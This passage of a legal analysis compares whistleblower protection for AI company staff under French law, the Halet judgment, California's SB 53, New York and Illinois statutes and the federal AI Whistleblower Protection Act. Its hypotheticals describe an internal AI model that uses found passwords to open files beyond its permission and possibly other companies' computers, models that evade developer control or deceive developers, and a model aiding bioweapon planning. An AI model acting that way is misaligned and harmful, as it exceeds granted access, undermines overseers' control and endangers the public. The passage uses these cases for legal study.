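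Workers can also lose protection by being too vague. The Cour de cassation requires a worker to speak clearly enough that her employer cannot legitimately fail to realise that she is reporting the facts in question. According to the Défenseur, doubts raised in a meeting or disagreements in emails between colleagues are not enough. Staff at AI companies may discuss risks every day and could wrongly assume that these discussions count as reports. An engineer who wants protection should write a separate message that is plainly a report.

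### How the general-interest entry has worked so far

Little evidence shows how much the words "threat or harm to the general interest" cover. In 2024 the Défenseur des droits described French case law on whistleblowers as "embryonic", and a judgment that clearly protects a report of lawful conduct is hard to find. This may be partly because workers who can point to a breach of law will normally do so, since that is the safer argument.

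The Défenseur's decisions give some guidance. Since the 2022 reform, anyone can ask the Défenseur for an opinion on whether they qualify as a whistleblower, and the Défenseur must give it within six months. Nearly 80 people asked in 2023. The opinion, known as a certification, resembles the certificate proposed in South Korea and has the same drawback of coming after the report. It does not bind the courts, but it can help in an urgent case. In early 2024, some employees who had reported their employer to the financial prosecutor and feared retaliation used theirs before an employment judge.

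One certified whistleblower, the son of a nursing-home resident, had repeatedly reported mistreatment and poor care at the home before he went to the press. The Défenseur found a serious and imminent danger that justified telling the public. In a later case, an employee and union delegate reported software that monitored the time workers spent not working. The Défenseur accepted that he had acted as a whistleblower under Sapin II.

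These cases show that the definition covers a wide range of subjects, but not that it protects reports of lawful conduct, because mistreating residents can be a crime and monitoring software can breach data protection law. It is unclear from the Défenseur's accounts which part of Article 6 applied.

The Défenseur most often refuses certification because the person complained only about harm to themselves. It has also refused to accept a general denunciation of a long-debated public policy, or mere questions about unclear legislation. By the same reasoning, an engineer who wrote that companies were developing AI too quickly would probably be joining a debate, whereas one who reported that her employer's new model had helped novices plan a cyberattack would be reporting a threat.

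The Défenseur says that the Cour de cassation does not require a worker to classify the facts when she makes her report. A commentary in Semaine sociale Lamy (2024), an employment law journal, argues that the judge need not classify them for her if she later goes to court. Her lawyer should therefore be ready to explain why the danger threatens the general interest.

She can also go straight to the public if information from her work reveals an imminent or obvious danger to the general interest, for example where there is a risk of irreversible harm. The EU directive has a similar rule, but only for breaches of law. The French rule does not apply if going public would harm national defence or security.

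### The facts of *Halet*

Raphaël Halet worked in Luxembourg for the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). The firm prepared tax returns for multinational companies and obtained advance rulings from the tax authorities on how much tax its clients would pay. The rulings were often very favourable, and the practice was legal in Luxembourg.

The rulings reached the press through another employee, an auditor whom the judgment calls A.D. The day before he left PwC in 2010, he copied 45,000 pages of confidential documents, including 538 files of rulings, and later gave the files to a journalist. After a television programme revealed some of them in 2012, Halet offered the same journalist more material. He handed over fourteen tax returns and two covering letters. An association of journalists put them online in 2014, in what became known as the Luxleaks affair.

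PwC dismissed Halet, and the Luxembourg courts convicted him of offences that included theft and breach of professional secrecy. The appeal court fined him 1,000 euros, but it protected A.D. as a whistleblower for giving the rulings to the journalist. It thought that Halet's documents had added nothing essential, new or previously unknown to the debate, and that the harm to PwC outweighed their value. Halet complained to Strasbourg that his conviction violated Article 10 of the Convention, which protects freedom of expression.

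### Three kinds of public-interest information

The European Court of Human Rights used six criteria from *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), a case about a public official who had disclosed confidential information. The criteria are the channel the worker chose, the authenticity of the information, the worker's good faith, the public interest in the information, the harm the disclosure caused, and the severity of the punishment. The Court considers each one and then decides whether the punishment was proportionate overall.

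Halet's documents were genuine and he had acted in good faith. The Court also accepted his decision to go to a journalist. It normally expects workers to report internally first, but PwC's tax work was lawful and was its ordinary business, so Halet had no wrongdoing to ask his managers to stop. An AI engineer could use the same argument if her company's ordinary business was to release dangerous models that no law restricted. But the Court accepts going to the media only where this is necessary, and a company might reply that she could have gone to a regulator.

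On the public interest, the Court distinguished three kinds of information.

| Kind of information | Weight of the public interest | Example from earlier cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful acts | Greatest | Suspicions that patients at a public hospital had been killed by euthanasia |
| Lawful but reprehensible acts | Usually less, but can be very important | Staff shortages at a state-owned company that cared for the elderly |
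| Matters that spark a debate about whether the public interest has been harmed | Least | None (new in *Halet*) |

A warning about a dangerous but lawful AI model fits best among the reprehensible acts. *Heinisch v. Germany* (2011), the case about care for the elderly, is the closest precedent because it also concerned vulnerable people whom an organisation had failed to protect properly. The last category is less useful to AI staff than it sounds, since the Court described it as information about how public authorities work. It might cover how a government uses a model to decide who receives benefits. The Court added that information of public interest can concern private companies in some cases, but did not make clear how far this extends the new category.

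### Weighing the harm

Under *Guja*, the public interest had to outweigh the harm to the employer. In *Halet*, the Court weighed it against every harmful effect of the disclosure. It counted the harm to PwC's reputation, to its clients, and to the public interest in preventing theft and preserving professional secrecy. The change makes the test harder for workers to meet. If an engineer leaked instructions for making a nerve agent to prove that a model could produce them, the Court would weigh the danger created by the leak as well as any harm to her employer.

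Halet won despite this change. The Court thought the Luxembourg judges had taken too narrow a view of the public interest, because a debate can continue for years and people sometimes have to raise the alarm several times before anyone acts. His documents also named companies the public had heard of, and they were easier to understand than the rulings because most taxpayers know what a tax return is. PwC's reputation had suffered some damage, but there was no sign of lasting harm.

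The Court concluded that the public interest outweighed all the harm and that the conviction was disproportionate, especially because it could discourage other whistleblowers. By twelve votes to five, it found a violation of Article 10 and ordered Luxembourg to pay Halet 15,000 euros in damages and 40,000 euros in costs.

### The dissenters' objection

Four of the five dissenting judges wrote a joint opinion arguing that the new test was too vague. They said that illegal acts are fairly easy to recognise, but that it is harder to decide which lawful acts are reprehensible, and that almost anything can spark a debate. Their examples included a political leader's health and the money in a politician's bank account, which professional secrecy protects for good reason. They thought that whistleblower status needed strict criteria because it can release people from the criminal law. Without such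 criteria, workers and prosecutors would face "difficult choices with uncertain outcomes". They also thought the new category unnecessary, because Halet had reported reprehensible acts.

The case supports their objection. The Luxembourg appeal court had applied the *Guja* criteria one by one, and the majority praised its diligence but found that it had reached the wrong result. If experienced judges with the whole case file could not predict the outcome, an employee deciding whether to speak can hardly be expected to.

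The majority did not reply to this objection directly. They said they valued stable and foreseeable case law, but they declined to define a whistleblower and insisted that protection depend on the circumstances of each case. Their best answer is perhaps the ranking itself, from which a worker can learn that her position is stronger if she reports an unlawful or reprehensible act than if she reports something merely controversial. They also refused to require that information be essential, new and previously unknown. Organisations intervening in the case pointed out that this requirement would create its own uncertainty, because a worker may not know what journalists already have.

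The objection is strongest for the new category. A tester with evidence that a model could kill people does not need that category, and she would have less reason to worry about how a court would see the public interest. She would still struggle to predict how the court would weigh that interest against the harm from her disclosure.

### What *Halet* can do for a private employee

The Convention binds states, not companies. Halet could complain about his conviction because a state had imposed it, but an engineer dismissed by a private AI company could not bring a case against the company before the Court. She would have to sue it in her own country and exhaust her appeals there. If she lost, she could complain to the Court that the state had failed to protect her freedom of expression, since the Court accepts that states must sometimes protect it against private employers.

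This would be a slow and limited remedy. PwC dismissed Halet in December 2014, and the Court ruled for him in February 2023. The Court can order the state to pay compensation, but it cannot order a company to give an engineer her job back. If the national judges had weighed the competing interests carefully, the Court would need strong reasons to overrule them.

*Halet* is likely to be more useful in national courts. The Luxembourg appeal court relied directly on Article 10 because it could not apply the national whistleblower law to the case. The Défenseur des droits says that French whistleblower law must be interpreted in light of the Strasbourg judgments, which should help a worker who reports a danger that breaks no law. In an EU country whose law covers only breaches, a worker could ask the judge to take *Halet* into account, but this might not be enough to win against a private employer.

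In France she already has stronger protection under Sapin II. Retaliation is void, and once she presents facts suggesting she made a protected report, the employer must justify its decision. The 2022 reform also protects her from criminal liability for taking documents if she learned of their contents lawfully. An engineer who copied test results from a project she worked on could rely on this, but one who hacked into another team's files probably could not.

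The Convention also binds Britain and every EU member state, but not South Korea, Japan or the United States. An engineer in California dismissed for reporting a danger that broke no law would have to rely on American law.

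## The United States: danger tests and the first laws written for AI developers

The United States has no general law protecting whistleblowers at private companies. Congress has protected them industry by industry, as LawAI explains, and the states have filled some of the gaps. For example, a federal railway statute protects a worker who reports in good faith "a hazardous safety or security condition", whether or not anyone has broken a rule. No federal statute gives the same protection to an engineer at a private AI company who reports a hazardous model.

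Her protection therefore depends mostly on the state she works in. New York and Illinois let her report a danger that breaks no law. California, where most of the leading developers have their headquarters, generally requires a breach of law. Since January 2026 some AI staff in California have also been able to report a lawful danger, but only if it could lead to a catastrophe.

### California's any-law test

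Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects an employee who reports information if she has reasonable cause to believe that it discloses a breach of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule or regulation. She can report it to a government agency, or to someone in the company who has authority over her or the power to investigate. In a 2023 case about a bartender's unpaid wages, the California Supreme Court held that a report can qualify even if the recipient already knows about the breach. This would help an engineer whose managers have seen the same test results.

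If the results reveal a danger but no breach of the law, her lawyer would have to look for a breach in the company's related conduct. For example, if the company misdescribed the results to customers, it may have broken the law on false advertising. But she would have to believe that the company was deceiving its customers, and a company that says nothing about a danger may not be deceiving anyone.

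In 2025 a group of experts advising California's governor on frontier AI considered how to protect people who report risks from lawful conduct. Its draft report seemed to suggest protecting them only if the company had violated its own policies. In their comments, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) called this limitation highly unusual and said it would discourage companies from adopting strong safety policies, since a company with no policy could never violate one. They recommended the federal Whistleblower Protection Act's test, a reasonable belief in a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".

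### What "substantial and specific" means

Congress first used this phrase in 1978. To illustrate it, a Senate committee said the law would protect a nuclear engineer who alleged that a reactor's cooling system was inadequate, but not an Environmental Protection Agency employee who complained in general terms that the agency was not protecting the environment.

The leading case is *Chambers v Department of the Interior* (2008). Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, told the *Washington Post* in 2003 that she had too few officers to keep parks and roads safe. One busy parkway, for instance, often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four, and accidents there had increased. The department dismissed her. The board that hears federal employees' appeals treated her statements as a disagreement about policy, but the Federal Circuit, the appeal court responsible for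 such cases, told it to consider three factors:

- **Likelihood.** A danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" does not qualify.
- **Timing.** Harm in the immediate or near future counts for much more than harm in the distant future.
- **Nature of the harm.** The worse the possible consequences, the more substantial the danger.

The court tied likelihood and timing to the word "specific" and consequences to "substantial". After a second appeal, the board ordered the department to reinstate her in 2011.

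For AI, the main question is whether the severity of a harm can make up for its low probability. The tester in the earlier example sees a 1% chance that a model will help someone start an epidemic that kills 10,000 people. That danger is substantial. But if it must also be specific, and a specific danger must be fairly probable, her report fails the test however many people might die. If a court instead weighs the three factors together, the number of possible deaths could outweigh the low probability.

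The Senate committee's reactor example supports weighing them together. A reactor with an inadequate cooling system will probably not melt down this year, but the committee presumably thought the engineer deserved protection because he could point to a particular defect and a meltdown would be terrible. A tester who has defeated the safeguards on a model her company is about to release can also point to a particular defect. A researcher who thinks AI systems in general will escape human control within twenty years sounds more like the Environmental Protection Agency employee.

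American courts therefore have more discretion than British tribunals applying *Kraus*, which requires the feared event to be more probable than not. But a worker cannot easily predict how a court will weigh the factors. Chambers, whose evidence included a count of police cars on a road, waited more than seven years to find out.

Engineers at private companies cannot sue under the federal Act, but *Chambers* matters to them because state legislatures and the sponsors of the federal AI bill have borrowed the Act's key phrase. State courts need not follow the Federal Circuit's reading of that phrase, but it is an obvious one for them to consult.

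### New York and Illinois

For decades, New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, required an employee to report a breach of law that also created a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Danger alone was not enough. In *Bordell v General Electric* (1996), the state's highest court held that the law required an actual breach, even if the employee reasonably believed there had been one. Since an amendment took effect in January 2022, workers have been able to report what they reasonably believe is either a breach of law or such a danger.

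Illinois made a similar change that took effect in January 2025, adding its danger test to a law that had covered only legal breaches. The worker needs a "good faith belief", which on its face means only that she must honestly believe in the danger. New York also requires the belief to be reasonable. The difference could matter for an AI engineer if most of her colleagues reject her interpretation of a test result.

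Neither statute mentions AI, so legislators have no list of AI risks to update. Both protect staff in the New York office of a Californian developer as well as nurses and factory workers. Both cover danger to health or safety, but they cover harm to elections or equality only if someone has broken a law. A weakness that would let a foreign government steal a model would also be hard to report under either statute unless the worker could explain how the theft would endanger people.

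### SB 53: the danger clause

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. By the rule of thumb used earlier, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to cross California's threshold.

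The Act added section 1107.1 to the Labor Code. The section protects certain employees who have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety resulting ...", or that the developer has violated the Act's transparency rules.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a model, or its use of one, will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. It must also happen in one of these ways:

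- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The tester in the epidemic example has a good case. The model would be helping with a biological weapon, and the possible deaths far exceed 50. She does not have to believe the epidemic is probable, because the definition requires only a material risk of disaster. A court could reasonably regard a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths as material. She would still have to show that the danger was specific and substantial, so the argument about *Chambers* could come up again.

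The company's best reply might be that anyone can find the same instructions in a library, because the definition excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. The tester would need to show that the model adds something, such as correcting a novice's mistakes at each step.

Other serious dangers fall outside the definition. If an employee finds that a chatbot has encouraged vulnerable users to kill themselves and that 60 have done so, the deaths do not qualify because they are 60 separate incidents. LawAI gives the example of a model that provides extremely effective guidance on making conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. It was criticising an earlier draft of the bill, but the enacted text also excludes this danger because conventional explosives are not on its list of weapons.

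If a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network, the developer can argue that the entry on cyberattacks does not apply, because the criminal provides a form of human oversight. The entry fits better if the model plans and carries out the attack on its own.

The definition also covers more than the whistleblower clause that uses it. A model that stole $2 billion from thousands of bank accounts would meet the threshold for property loss. But the clause also requires a danger to public health or safety, which such a theft would not obviously create. The property-loss threshold therefore does little to protect whistleblowers unless the same event also puts people in danger.

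The clause is broader than the EU's AI Act in one respect. The definition covers the development, storage and use of a model as well as its release, so an employee can report a catastrophic risk from a model that the company uses only internally.

### Who can use the danger clause

The danger clause protects only a "covered employee", which the Act defines as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around its controls. A member of a safety-testing team should qualify, but a software engineer in another department who comes across the team's test results probably would not, and neither would an outside contractor.

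An earlier draft of the bill covered more people. The table compares the enacted law with that draft, which LawAI analysed in 2025 and some early commentary describes.

| | Earlier draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Damage | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| People protected | Employees, contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
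| Other protected reports | False or misleading statements about managing critical risk | Any violation of the Act's transparency rules |
| What developers may not use to block reports | Rules, regulations and policies | Rules, regulations, policies and contracts |

The legislature lowered the casualty threshold and extended the ban to contracts, which answered one of LawAI's criticisms, but it also greatly reduced the number of people who could benefit. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

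The drafters probably chose a narrow group to avoid a fight. The governor had vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and LawAI thought even the earlier draft of SB 53 was "clearly drafted to minimize controversy". A narrow group can also be defended on the merits, because safety staff are the best judges of a catastrophic risk and fewer people can then disclose sensitive details. This is not a strong argument here, because the clause protects reports to the state Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to the press. An engineer outside the safety team who told the Attorney General about a dangerous test would not be making sensitive details public.

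### Breaches of SB 53 and the older law

The word "illusion" is too strong, because section 1102.5 still applies. SB 53 is a state statute, so any employee in California who reasonably believes that a developer has violated it can report the violation under section 1102.5, whatever their job. The restriction to covered employees matters mainly for reports of dangers that involve no violation of law.

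SB 53 has also given employees more violations to report. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

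The duty to comply with the framework probably matters most. Suppose a developer promises in its framework not to release a model that helps novices make biological weapons until outside experts have tested its safeguards, and managers skip the tests to meet a launch date. Before 2026 this was a broken promise, but it now violates state law and carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million. A marketing employee who learns of it can report it to the Attorney General.

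Bullock and Arnold's objection to the draft report applies here too. If the framework had promised only "appropriate" testing, the marketing employee would have found it much harder to identify a violation. A developer can therefore reduce what most of its staff may report by writing a vaguer framework. The safety team would still be able to report the danger itself, which is a good reason to extend the danger clause to everyone else.

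### Lawsuits under existing law

In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in federal court in California. According to his complaint, he had warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and one had already cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door during a malfunction. He says Figure dismissed him in September 2025, days after his most direct complaints, and told him its business direction had changed. The company said publicly that it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations were false.

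A court may reject these allegations, but relevant laws are easier to find for robots than for chatbots. Employers have long had duties to protect their staff from dangerous machinery, so an engineer in Gruendel's position can argue that he was reporting a breach of workplace-safety law. He also says he objected when the company cut back a safety plan it had shown investors, which he thought could look like fraud. A tester who fears that a model will help strangers make a weapon has no equally familiar safety law to cite.

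Employees of publicly traded companies can sometimes use the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 federal law passed after accounting scandals such as Enron's. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, it may protect reports of securities fraud, shareholder fraud or breaches of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules. It is a listed-law test, so a report about a danger can qualify only if the company has misled investors about that danger. LawAI reports that lawyers for some of the OpenAI staff who wanted a right to warn wrote to the SEC, arguing that the company's secrecy agreements broke SEC rules.

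The early history of Sarbanes-Oxley shows why a whistleblower law needs to define clearly whom it covers. The senators behind its whistleblower clause complained that the Department of Labor had read it too narrowly. They said that more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases had been dismissed, many because the worker was employed by a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress amended the law in 2010 to include subsidiaries, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that it also protected employees of a listed company's contractors. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) cite this history in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis that AIWI helped to produce, because they fear that the proposed federal AI law would have a similar gap.

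### The federal bill

That proposal is the U.S. Senate's *S. 1792* (2025), introduced by Chuck Grassley with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu introduced a companion bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. R. 3460* (2025), on the same day. The legislation would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who reasonably believe that they are reporting one of these:

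- a violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI;
- a failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security vulnerability, which Legal 500 describes as a lapse that may let outsiders steal or hack certain AI technology, or let foreign entities acquire it.

The bill is much broader than SB 53. It has no minimum number of deaths and no list of ways a model might cause them, so it could cover the conventional explosives and probably the chatbot that encourages suicide. It would protect a software engineer as readily as a safety tester. The entry on security vulnerabilities is also useful because an engineer who reports that a foreign government might steal a model would not have to explain whom the theft would hurt.

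The bill's weak point is the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", which Gitau and colleagues say has no precedent in federal whistleblower law. They argue that a worker would have to show both that there was a danger and that the company responded inadequately. The bill does not define an appropriate response, so courts could take years to settle what it means. In the meantime, a company could point to almost any response, however cosmetic, and claim that the worker had no protection. Gitau and colleagues recommend deleting the phrase and protecting reports of the danger itself, as the Whistleblower Protection Act does.

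This is mostly right, but it slightly overstates the worker's burden. Under the reasonable-belief standard, she would have to prove only that she could reasonably think the response was inadequate, not that it was. If the company had added a filter and she had defeated it in ten minutes, the filter would be a weak defence.

The phrase creates another problem that is harder to solve. Suppose a tester discovers that a model can help to make a nerve agent. She tells her manager the same day, and he dismisses her the next. When she made the report, the company had not yet failed to respond, because nobody else knew about the danger. Read literally, the clause might protect her only if she waited for the company to do nothing and then complained again. A court might avoid this result by treating her dismissal as the failure to respond, but the protection is supposed to depend on what she reported,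 not on what happened next.

The phrase has a possible justification. Almost any powerful model poses some danger, and developers employ people to find it. If the clause didn't mention the company's response, a routine test report might count as whistleblowing, and any later dispute with its author could become a retaliation case. The office of Senator Chris Coons, one of the bill's sponsors, summarises the clause as covering "failures to respond to substantial dangers" (2025), which suggests that the sponsors meant dangers a company had neglected. But the Whistleblower Protection Act has operated for decades without such a phrase, and the words "substantial and specific" already exclude many routine findings. A company can also defend itself by showing that it had another reason for the dismissal.

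Gitau and colleagues also object that the bill covers violations of federal law but not state law. Most binding American rules on frontier AI come from the states, so an employee who reported a violation of SB 53 would not be reporting a violation as the bill defines it. She might still use the danger clause if the violation was dangerous. If it was not, for example if the company had published a misleading summary of its tests, she would need a state whistleblower law. Gitau and colleagues propose a modest change, which is to add state laws on AI but not all state laws.

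The bill does not cover some outside evaluators. A researcher at an independent testing organisation may learn that a developer has published only the flattering results of her tests, but she is neither the developer's employee nor its contractor, since any agreement is between the developer and her organisation. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. This gap will matter more as developers bring in more outside testers and auditors.

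### The bill's prospects in Congress

The bill went to the Senate's Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the usual debate and votes but that any one senator can block by objecting. The attempt failed, and Legal 500 still described the bill as pending on 5 November.

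The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses, and its supporters have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Three of the Senate bill's six original sponsors were Democrats, so the change of majority need not hurt it. Its supporters could also use a new version to remove the phrase about appropriate responses.

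### What federal pre-emption would do

Congress may also weaken the state protections by pre-empting them, which means passing a federal law that overrides state rules on the same subject. President Trump has wanted pre-emption for AI, and in December 2025 he ordered federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). An executive order cannot itself repeal a state statute.

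A draft bill that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026 would pre-empt state laws on how developers build AI models. The pre-emption would end after three years unless Congress renewed it. States could still regulate how people use AI, and the bill would not affect general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that civil society groups, AI safety advocates and labour groups criticised the draft.

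Such pre-emption would affect each state's whistleblowers differently. The danger tests in New York and Illinois would probably survive, because they apply to all kinds of employers and do not regulate how anyone builds a model. California's section 1102.5 would probably survive too. But SB 53's danger clause applies only to frontier developers, which makes it much easier to describe as a law about AI development. If it were pre-empted, Californian AI staff would lose their only statutory protection designed for reports of dangers to the public that break no law.

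Reports of violations might be affected less. If Congress replaced California's transparency rules with federal ones, section 1102.5 would automatically cover violations of the federal rules, because it applies to any law. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a separate bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, contains possible replacements. According to Saxena, it would require developers to publish details of their frontier models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and let independent organisations check their work. If a federal law removed the state rules and put little in their place, whistleblowers would be worse off because there would be fewer violations to report.

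Many Democrats and some Republicans oppose broad pre-emption. WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reports that supporters argue companies cannot comply with 50 different sets of rules, and that Representative Kat Cammack, a Republican, expected the issue to be among the hardest for Congress to negotiate. By the end of November Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to pre-empt only state laws less stringent than the federal one, though Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Under that version, a court would have to decide whether SB 53's danger clause was less stringent than the federal law. If the federal law contained no danger test for private AI staff, California could argue that its clause was stricter and should stay in force.

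## Four AI safety disclosures under each law

The easiest way to compare these laws is to apply all of them to the same reports. The four below are hypothetical:

- The weapon report: tests show that a new model gives substantial help towards making a biological weapon, and the company releases it with safeguards that the worker thinks are inadequate.
- The internal-model report: a model that only the company's own staff use does not reliably stay within the limits they have set for it.
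- The promise report: the company has dropped a voluntary safety commitment but still tells the public that it keeps it.
- The pace report: a researcher believes that AI systems are taking over AI research so quickly that humans are more likely to lose control of them, but she can point to no specific event.

We assume that each law covers this kind of worker and that she reports to an authority entitled to receive her report. We also assume that her employer is a large developer whose biggest models exceed the EU and California compute thresholds. Her protection then depends only on what she reports.

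These assumptions remove some real obstacles. For example, *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) warns that an employer may argue that a safety tester is not protected because she was only doing her job when she raised a risk. The employer's argument is weaker here because testers do not normally report to outside authorities as part of their work.

| | Weapon report | Internal-model report | Promise report | Pace report |
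|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Arguable | Unprotected | Arguable | Unprotected |
| Japan | Unprotected | Unprotected | Arguable | Unprotected |
| EU | Protected | Arguable | Arguable | Unprotected |
| UK | Protected | Arguable | Arguable | Unprotected |
| France | Protected | Arguable | Protected | Arguable |
| California's SB 53 | Protected | Arguable | Protected | Unprotected |
| S. 1792 (federal bill) | Protected | Arguable | Arguable | Unprotected |

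"Protected" means that the worker would probably win an argument about material scope, "unprotected" means that she would probably lose it, and "arguable" means that she could win or lose. No court appears to have decided a case like any of these, so every verdict is based on the law's wording and on cases about other subjects. The last row shows what S. 1792 would do if Congress passed it unchanged.

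### A model that helps with a biological weapon

Suppose the company asked 30 people with no laboratory training to plan how to produce a dangerous virus. None produced a workable plan with a search engine, but nine did with the model. The company added a filter. The worker got past it in an afternoon, but the company still released the model.

The company may not have broken any law. LawAI considered an almost identical case before California passed SB 53 and concluded that the state's any-law test would protect the worker only if the release violated some law or regulation. Whether the worker is protected therefore depends on whether a country either protects reports of danger or has made it illegal to neglect this kind of danger.

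Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the company to mitigate systemic risks. If one person can defeat its filter in an afternoon, the worker has reasonable grounds to think the company has broken this requirement. Her case would be weaker if the filter had resisted weeks of attempts and she just distrusted filters in general. It would also drop to "arguable" in a member state that had not added the AI Act to its whistleblower law.

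Because anyone can already use the model, a British worker can say that the company is endangering people now and avoid the dispute about what "likely" means. A tribunal might still think the chance of an epidemic too small to count as a danger. She could then rely on a breach of the general duty in the Health and Safety at Work Act, if she had such a breach in mind when she made the report. A French worker needs only a threat to the general interest, and this is a very clear one.

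SB 53 fits the report well, but a company could dispute how expert the model's help was. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires "expert-level assistance" with the weapon in its definition of catastrophic risk, but does not define "expert-level". A model that only found and summarised the right papers might save a novice months of work without doing anything that needed an expert. If it also diagnosed why an experiment had failed and suggested a remedy, the worker's argument would be much stronger.

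The company could also argue that the same information was publicly available, which the Act excludes. The comparison with the search engine is fairly good evidence against this, since the novices could not produce a workable plan without the model. A tester who expects to report such a danger would do well to keep the results of these comparisons.

SB 53's whistleblower provisions cover more models than most of the Act does. Most of the Act concerns "frontier models", those above the compute threshold, but the whistleblower provisions refer to a "foundation model", which can be a general-purpose model of any size. California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107* uses the term in its list of safety incidents, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* quotes it in the definition of catastrophic risk. If the developer had put the dangerous abilities into a small model, the worker could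 still report it. The provisions do not help staff at a company that makes only small models, because the developer must itself have trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold.

Legal protection for the whistleblower does not guarantee that anyone will act on the report. LawAI points out that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has not broken any law.

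The federal bill would probably protect the worker too. LawAI considers the bill's coverage of dangers that break no law to be its most important feature. US Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) refers to a danger that AI "may pose", which should make it easier to defend a report about a fairly unlikely disaster. The company would say that adding the filter was an appropriate response, the defence that Gitau and colleagues fear, but the worker has direct evidence that the filter doesn't work.

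The bill has a minor exclusion for any "common commercial product within which artificial intelligence is embedded", such as a word processor. A company that had built the model into its office software might try to rely on this exclusion, although the report would be about the model, not the software.

South Korea is a closer call. The report qualifies if the annex lists the AI Basic Act and the company's conduct breaches one of the Act's safety duties that carries a sanction. Otherwise, the worker would have to rely on something like the duty to report product defects, which protects the company's customers but not the victims of a customer's attack.

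A Japanese worker would probably not qualify for protection. Breaches of the AI Promotion Act carry no penalty. Professional negligence is a crime only once it has caused death or injury, so she would have to believe an attack was about to happen. Laws against biological weapons would be little help to her if they require intent, because a company that releases a poorly protected model does not usually intend for anyone to make a weapon.

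California's law and the federal bill would probably give different results if the harm were more diffuse. Gantt, a student at Harvard Law School, gives the example of an employee who reveals that a model makes users emotionally attached to it and contributes to psychotic episodes. He thinks this would probably not be a catastrophic risk under SB 53 but would certainly be a substantial and specific danger under the bill. "Certainly" is a little strong, since nobody knows how courts would interpret the bill, but he is right about the contrast, because SB 53 counts only harm from a single incident and each user's psychotic episode would be a separate one.

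LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently fall below SB 53's threshold, whereas New York's danger test can cover a danger to a single person. Ganz and Koch recommend that legislators protect reports of danger regardless of how the danger arises. They would accept a threshold like SB 53's as a fallback, preferably without its list of ways a model might cause the harm.

### An internal model that exceeds its limits

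In this case the company uses an unreleased model to maintain its own software. The model has permission to work on one set of files, but according to the logs, in about 4% of tasks it finds a password and opens something else. The managers know this but still use the model because it saves them a lot of time and has not yet hurt anyone.

The result depends largely on what the model opens. If it opens only a folder of old test data, the company has probably broken no law and endangered no one. If it opens customers' private conversations, the company may be breaching its duty to keep personal data secure. EU and British workers could report that breach without mentioning AI safety, and a Japanese worker would at least have a listed law to cite.

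If the model enters another company's computers, it may be doing what would be a crime for a person. Computer-crime laws usually require knowledge or intent on somebody's part, which gives the company a defence the first time. That defence weakens each time managers see the logs and let the model continue. An employee who reported the tenth intrusion would therefore have a better argument that somebody was committing a crime than one who reported the first, even if the model had behaved identically.

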